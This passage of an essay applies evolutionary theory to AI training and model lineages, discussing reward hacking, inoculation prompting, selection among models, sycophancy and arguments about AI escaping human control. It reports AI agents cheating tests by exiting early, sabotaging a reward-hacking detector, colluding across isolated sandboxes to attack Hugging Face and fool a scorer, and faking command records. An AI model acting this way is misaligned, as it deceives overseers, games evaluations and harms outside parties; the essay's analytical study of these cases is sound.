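That was supervised training on fixed examples. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing the task. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat was to exit the program early so that the tests appeared to have passed.

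The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations where it couldn't cheat on tests. When the researchers asked it to help with a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They then repeated the training with a line in the instructions saying reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

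*Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and colleagues, gives a harmless example of how this can work in supervised training. They trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model, tested without that instruction, wrote in capitals but mostly not in Spanish. They favour the explanation that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. The more probable a word already is, the less supervised training pushes up its score. If the instruction raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make the capitals less surprising, so the model still learns to use them by default.

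This explanation doesn't directly apply to the coding tasks, where the model was learning by reward and ended up cheating nearly every time with or without the extra line. There the instruction seems to have changed how the model interpreted its cheating. When the model cheats without permission, training may also strengthen whatever it has learned from human texts about people who cheat, whereas cheating with permission is compatible with being a cooperative assistant.

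If "behaviour" means only the text a model produces, these results show that training doesn't select on behaviour alone. A defender of the behavioral selection model could reply that cheating with permission and cheating without it are different behaviours. That is reasonable, but the prediction then depends on how the trained model interprets its instructions, and one can't learn that from the rewards.

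The results show that developers can influence a model's motives by explaining why a behaviour is rewarded, which has no equivalent in natural selection. They also support the comparison with evolution by confirming that training can produce motives nobody intended, since the training tasks didn't reward sabotaging a detection tool. Inoculation has only reduced this problem in the cases that researchers thought to measure, using models that already understood a great deal about human behaviour.

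### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

Outside experiments, investigators have to infer an AI system's goal from what it leaves behind. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were meant to be taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a piece of secret data, the flag. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.

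Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. All three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

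The agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours of setting up their main message board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. They hoped records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would help them fool it. One coordinating agent also hoped to find a route to the programs under attack, so that the agents could swap them for easier ones. Other agents found no such route, and the coordinating agent then seemed to lose interest, although it may have run out of budget.

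In fact OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Someone who knew this and saw only the agents' actions would have found the attack pointless. It makes sense only given the agents' false belief that there was a check, which the investigators learned about from the agents' reasoning.

Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. This counts against the idea that they were pure fitness-seekers, but not decisively, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. Another agent set a trap to gather information about the scorer, then removed it just before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high. The agents seem to have wanted both to pass the test and to help their peers,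 which sounds more like a kludge of motives than a single overriding aim. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which might explain why they helped each other. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced any of this behaviour, so the incident can't show whether the behavioral selection model would have predicted it.

The evidence about motive has weaknesses too. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Agents had also faked the record of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

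Part of the story weakens Pope's case that the leap in human abilities has no parallel in AI. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others. New conventions, such as personal mailboxes, also spread from agent to agent. Pope attributes the rise of human abilities to learning that outlives the learner, and these agents did a little of this in a few days, without any change to their parameters. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that something similar will happen to motives. If AI systems become stable enough to develop a culture, their motives may keep changing after release, and knowing what training rewarded would not be enough to predict them.

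## Selection among AI models by developers and users

A developer who trains several versions of a model, releases the best and builds the next model from it is doing something like breeding. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats gradient descent as the development of one model, and whole trained models as the things that can evolve. People copy, modify, release and abandon these models. They also *distil* them, which means training a new model on an old one's outputs. These models form a population, so Lewontin's conditions can be applied to them.

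### Variation, success and inheritance

Variation among AI models is easy to find. According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), the website Hugging Face hosted more than three million models by 2026. Most models in public collections descend from a few large ones. People *fine-tune* a published model by training it further on their own data, or *merge* several models by averaging their parameters.

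Models also vary in success. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the site, reports that some families are far larger than others. A family may be large because its founder came from a famous company rather than because it was a better model. In Godfrey-Smith's scheme, a population is less Darwinian when success depends on circumstances like this rather than on the individuals' own features.

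As for inheritance, Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family tend to share traits. But "siblings", models that people fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would usually make siblings resemble the parent more than each other. If two copies of a model each change in one trait out of many, they will probably change in different traits, so each differs from the parent in one trait and from its sibling in two. But if two people fine-tune a general model to answer medical questions, both versions may change in the same five traits, and one of them in a sixth. They then differ from the parent in five or six traits but from each other in only one.

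Selection can still occur when people direct changes in this way, but it explains less of the outcome. In the Price equation, these changes count as transmission.

### Parents and offspring

What a new model inherits depends on how people make it:

| Method | Parent | What the new model inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One model | All the parameters |
| Fine-tuning | One model | The parameters, with changes |
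| Merging | Two or more models | A combination of their parameters |
| Distillation | Usually one model | Behaviour, but not necessarily parameters |
| Training from scratch | No single model | Training code, data and methods |

Training from scratch is the hardest case, because the new model gets no parameters from an earlier one. Its developers do, however, reuse much of the training recipe behind their last successful model. Each animal also grows its heart anew from an inherited genome, so perhaps the recipe is like the genome and the trained model is like the organism. The comparison is loose, because developers rewrite the recipe on purpose and borrow ideas from competitors. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that such borrowing mixes the lines of descent, which makes the process less like typical natural selection.

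It is also unclear what counts as one individual. A popular chatbot runs as many copies at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that these copies share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect all of them. If each running copy is an individual, adding servers enlarges the population without adding variation. Counting each distinct set of weights instead gives a smaller population whose members differ.

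Models with several parents raise a problem that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin put to Darwin. If offspring are an average of their parents, a rare useful trait shrinks by half at every cross and disappears before selection can establish it. Gilestro found that training a model on the average of its parents' outputs has the same effect. Combining the parents in a way that preserves each one's strongest contribution avoids this loss, and some merged language models outperformed all of their specialised parents.

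Model families can also change without any selection. When each model trains only on its predecessor's output, rare abilities disappear because the training sample happens to leave them out. In Gilestro's simplest version of this process, which follows the standard equation for genetic drift, diversity is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* each generation, where *n* is the number of training examples. With 200 examples, about 61% of the diversity remains after 100 generations. Adding ten real examples per generation keeps diversity at about 95% of that in real data, even if there are many more inherited examples. When Gilestro ran the process on an image-generating network without real data, its thirty kinds of image fell to one within fifteen generations. An ability missing from a whole family may therefore have disappeared by chance, rather than because users had no use for it.

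### Programs with an evolutionary loop

Some AI systems are designed to vary and select things. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that uses AI to propose solutions, evaluate them and keep the improved ones for further work. The solutions are computer programs, and it is these programs that evolve, not the AI that writes them.

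In the Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, the AI agents themselves evolve. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the new system relies on measured performance, as Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains. It works roughly like this:

1. The system starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code.
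2. It picks an agent from its collection and asks the language model for one change. The instruction, which Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick* quotes from IEEE Spectrum, is to make "a new, interesting, version of the sampled agent".
3. It tests the new agent on bug fixes and other coding problems.
4. Agents with good results are more likely to become parents.

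The variation is partly directed, because the language model doesn't make changes at random. But unlike gradient descent, the system has rival variants, and their test results determine which of them have descendants. Suppose an agent that fixes 30 of 100 bugs has two offspring, one that fixes 36 and one that fixes 12. If the better one succeeds because it checks its work before submitting, and later agents descend from it, they will check their work because doing so helped an ancestor. This habit would be an adaptation in the historical sense. Gradient descent still produced the language model that every agent uses.

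The tests also determine what counts as success, and they can be wrong. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, individuals choose between two actions, A and B, and in each generation only one of the actions leads to offspring. If A is the right choice 80% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 80% of its members choose A. A lineage in which everyone chose A would die out the first time B was right. When the share choosing A is *f*, the growth that the lineage loses per generation is

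0.8 ln(0.8/*f*) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − *f*)).

At *f* = 0.9 the lost growth is about 0.044. Suppose the agents generate variants of themselves and keep those that score best on a test that wrongly treats 0.6 as ideal. As *f* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, their test scores improve, but the lost growth rises to about 0.092. Trying more variants only gets them to 0.6 sooner. Differences in actual reproduction can correct the error, though this may take a long time.

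A few researchers have built models that copy themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that reproduce a "genome" written by a much larger model. The copies varied and passed on their variations, but the simplest version copied itself too accurately to show whether selection could improve it, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population.

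### Hendrycks's argument and the example of dogs

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects selection among AI systems to turn out badly for people. Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument of his 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ, some are more successful than others, and later systems retain features of earlier ones.
2. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold, so AI systems will evolve by natural selection.
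3. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example when it helps relatives or when others return the favour.
4. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems that are far more capable than people, so the most selfish systems will win.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness follows. Dogs bred by humans also meet these conditions, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because Lewontin's conditions cover both. Boudry and Friederich agree that they do, but argue that his prediction depends on *blind* selection, which his premises don't establish.

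They use Godfrey-Smith's scheme to explain why the difference matters. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, so they can make large leaps instead of waiting for small accidental improvements. More importantly, engineers choose which systems to continue. The more foresight guides the process, the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind selection produces. They also define a domesticated population as one whose reproduction people control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

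One objection is that a clever AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness is already there. If natural selection were the source, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

That is a good reply to Hendrycks, whose argument is about how selfishness would arise. It is less reassuring about safety, because training alone can produce unwanted motives, as it did in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments. Developers would then have to use selection to remove them. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models have a dangerous fault and a test detects 8 of them. Discarding those 8 reduces the share of faulty models from 10% to about 2%, but the test misses the two that remain. If the developers build on either of them, the next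 generation may inherit a fault that is harder to detect.

Foresight is less effective in markets because no one plans their overall result. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between products often meets Lewontin's conditions, that consumers do much of the selecting, and that this competition can lead to outcomes no company intended. They still distinguish market competition from blind selection, and argue that even ruthless competition need not produce selfish AI.

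### Breeders and ecosystems

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher renewed the debate in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, uses its title to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The paper distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control.

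The computer program Tierra illustrates the second kind. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes how small programs in Tierra copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites that exploited other parasites, although nobody had set out to breed either.

Müller and colleagues think that breeding could also fail. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that farmers bred animals for traits that don't help them escape human control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help the systems escape. Attempts to stop AI systems from reproducing would also favour those that could evade the attempts, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

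Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that greater ability at one task doesn't by itself produce a desire for power. But the example doesn't cover systems that deal with people or operate other computers, which could find it easier to evade control as their abilities improve.

Müller and colleagues had also objected that anyone can copy and modify an open model. A company may select for docility, a social media platform for user engagement, and criminals for hacking ability. Boudry compares this to medieval crop breeding, which many farmers did without a central plan. The different preferences of companies, platforms and criminals would make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same direction. He accepts that some people will breed harmful systems, but attributes the harm to those people's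 purposes rather than to blind evolution.

Boudry then published a shorter version of his criticism in the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare disasters. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour and appearance, without knowing any genetics.

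The comparison with dogs understates the risk, because a fault in one dog affects far fewer people than a fault in a model with many identical copies. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If people then use it 10 million times, it will fail about 100 times.

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software rather than the end of the world. The two sides also disagree about how soon such systems could appear. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but think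 it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Selection also needs variation, which exact copying doesn't provide. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators ask whether a system can become a lineage by checking whether it can create new instances, vary its prompts, memories or code, and pass those variations on. Regulators would also check whether the system faces selection pressures and can access outside resources, such as rented computers.

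### Two explanations of flattery

Boudry says that companies, regulators and consumers press AI to be obedient and helpful, even to the point of *sycophancy*, or flattering the user. This pressure could have produced a flattering model in two ways. The people who rated its answers during training may have preferred agreeable ones, so reinforcement learning made such answers more common. Or users may have chosen the more flattering of several models, so developers kept those and built on them.

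Flattery would be an adaptation in the historical sense only under the second history, in which flattering models did better than their rivals. The two explanations are compatible. An embryo's cells build its heart, and selection explains why embryos build hearts. Similarly, gradient descent could build the flattery into each model, while the market explains why developers keep using a training recipe that produces it.

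In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in how it behaves, because its propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives people. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison to domestication. If users prefer a model that tells them comforting falsehoods, and its developer builds the next model from it, the falsehoods have helped it leave descendants. This can happen without the model wanting descendants, just as a moth can evolve camouflage without wanting it.

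The evidence that the market has shaped a trait in this way is weak. Boudry cites newer models' better scores on alignment tests, which he attributes to domestication. But he also says that companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, and retraining alone could raise the scores.

Average flattery can rise through either selection or transmission, so the average alone can't show which occurred. Suppose four models have flattery scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. If users abandon the least flattering model and developers copy the other three equally, the average rises to 6 through selection. If all four survive and their developers retrain each one to be a point more flattering, the average also rises to 6, but entirely through transmission. Distinguishing the two requires following individual lineages. The directed changes that Laufer and colleagues found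 suggest that transmission matters a great deal among fine-tuned models, although the models on Hugging Face may not be typical of commercial chatbots.

Even a record of which models users abandoned might not identify the trait that mattered. If users choose a flattering model because it writes good code, they also get the flattery, and developers who copy the model copy both traits. In Sober's terms, there would be selection *of* flattering models but selection *for* good code. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides better evidence of selection because it records each agent's parent and test results, but its tests measure coding and not what users like.

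A developer could test the market explanation by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model that differ only in how much they flatter, then building the next model from the version that kept more users. If that was the more flattering version and its successors inherited the trait, flattery would be an adaptation in that lineage. On the selected-effects theory, its function would be to keep users, even if gradient descent had first produced it because raters liked agreeable answers.
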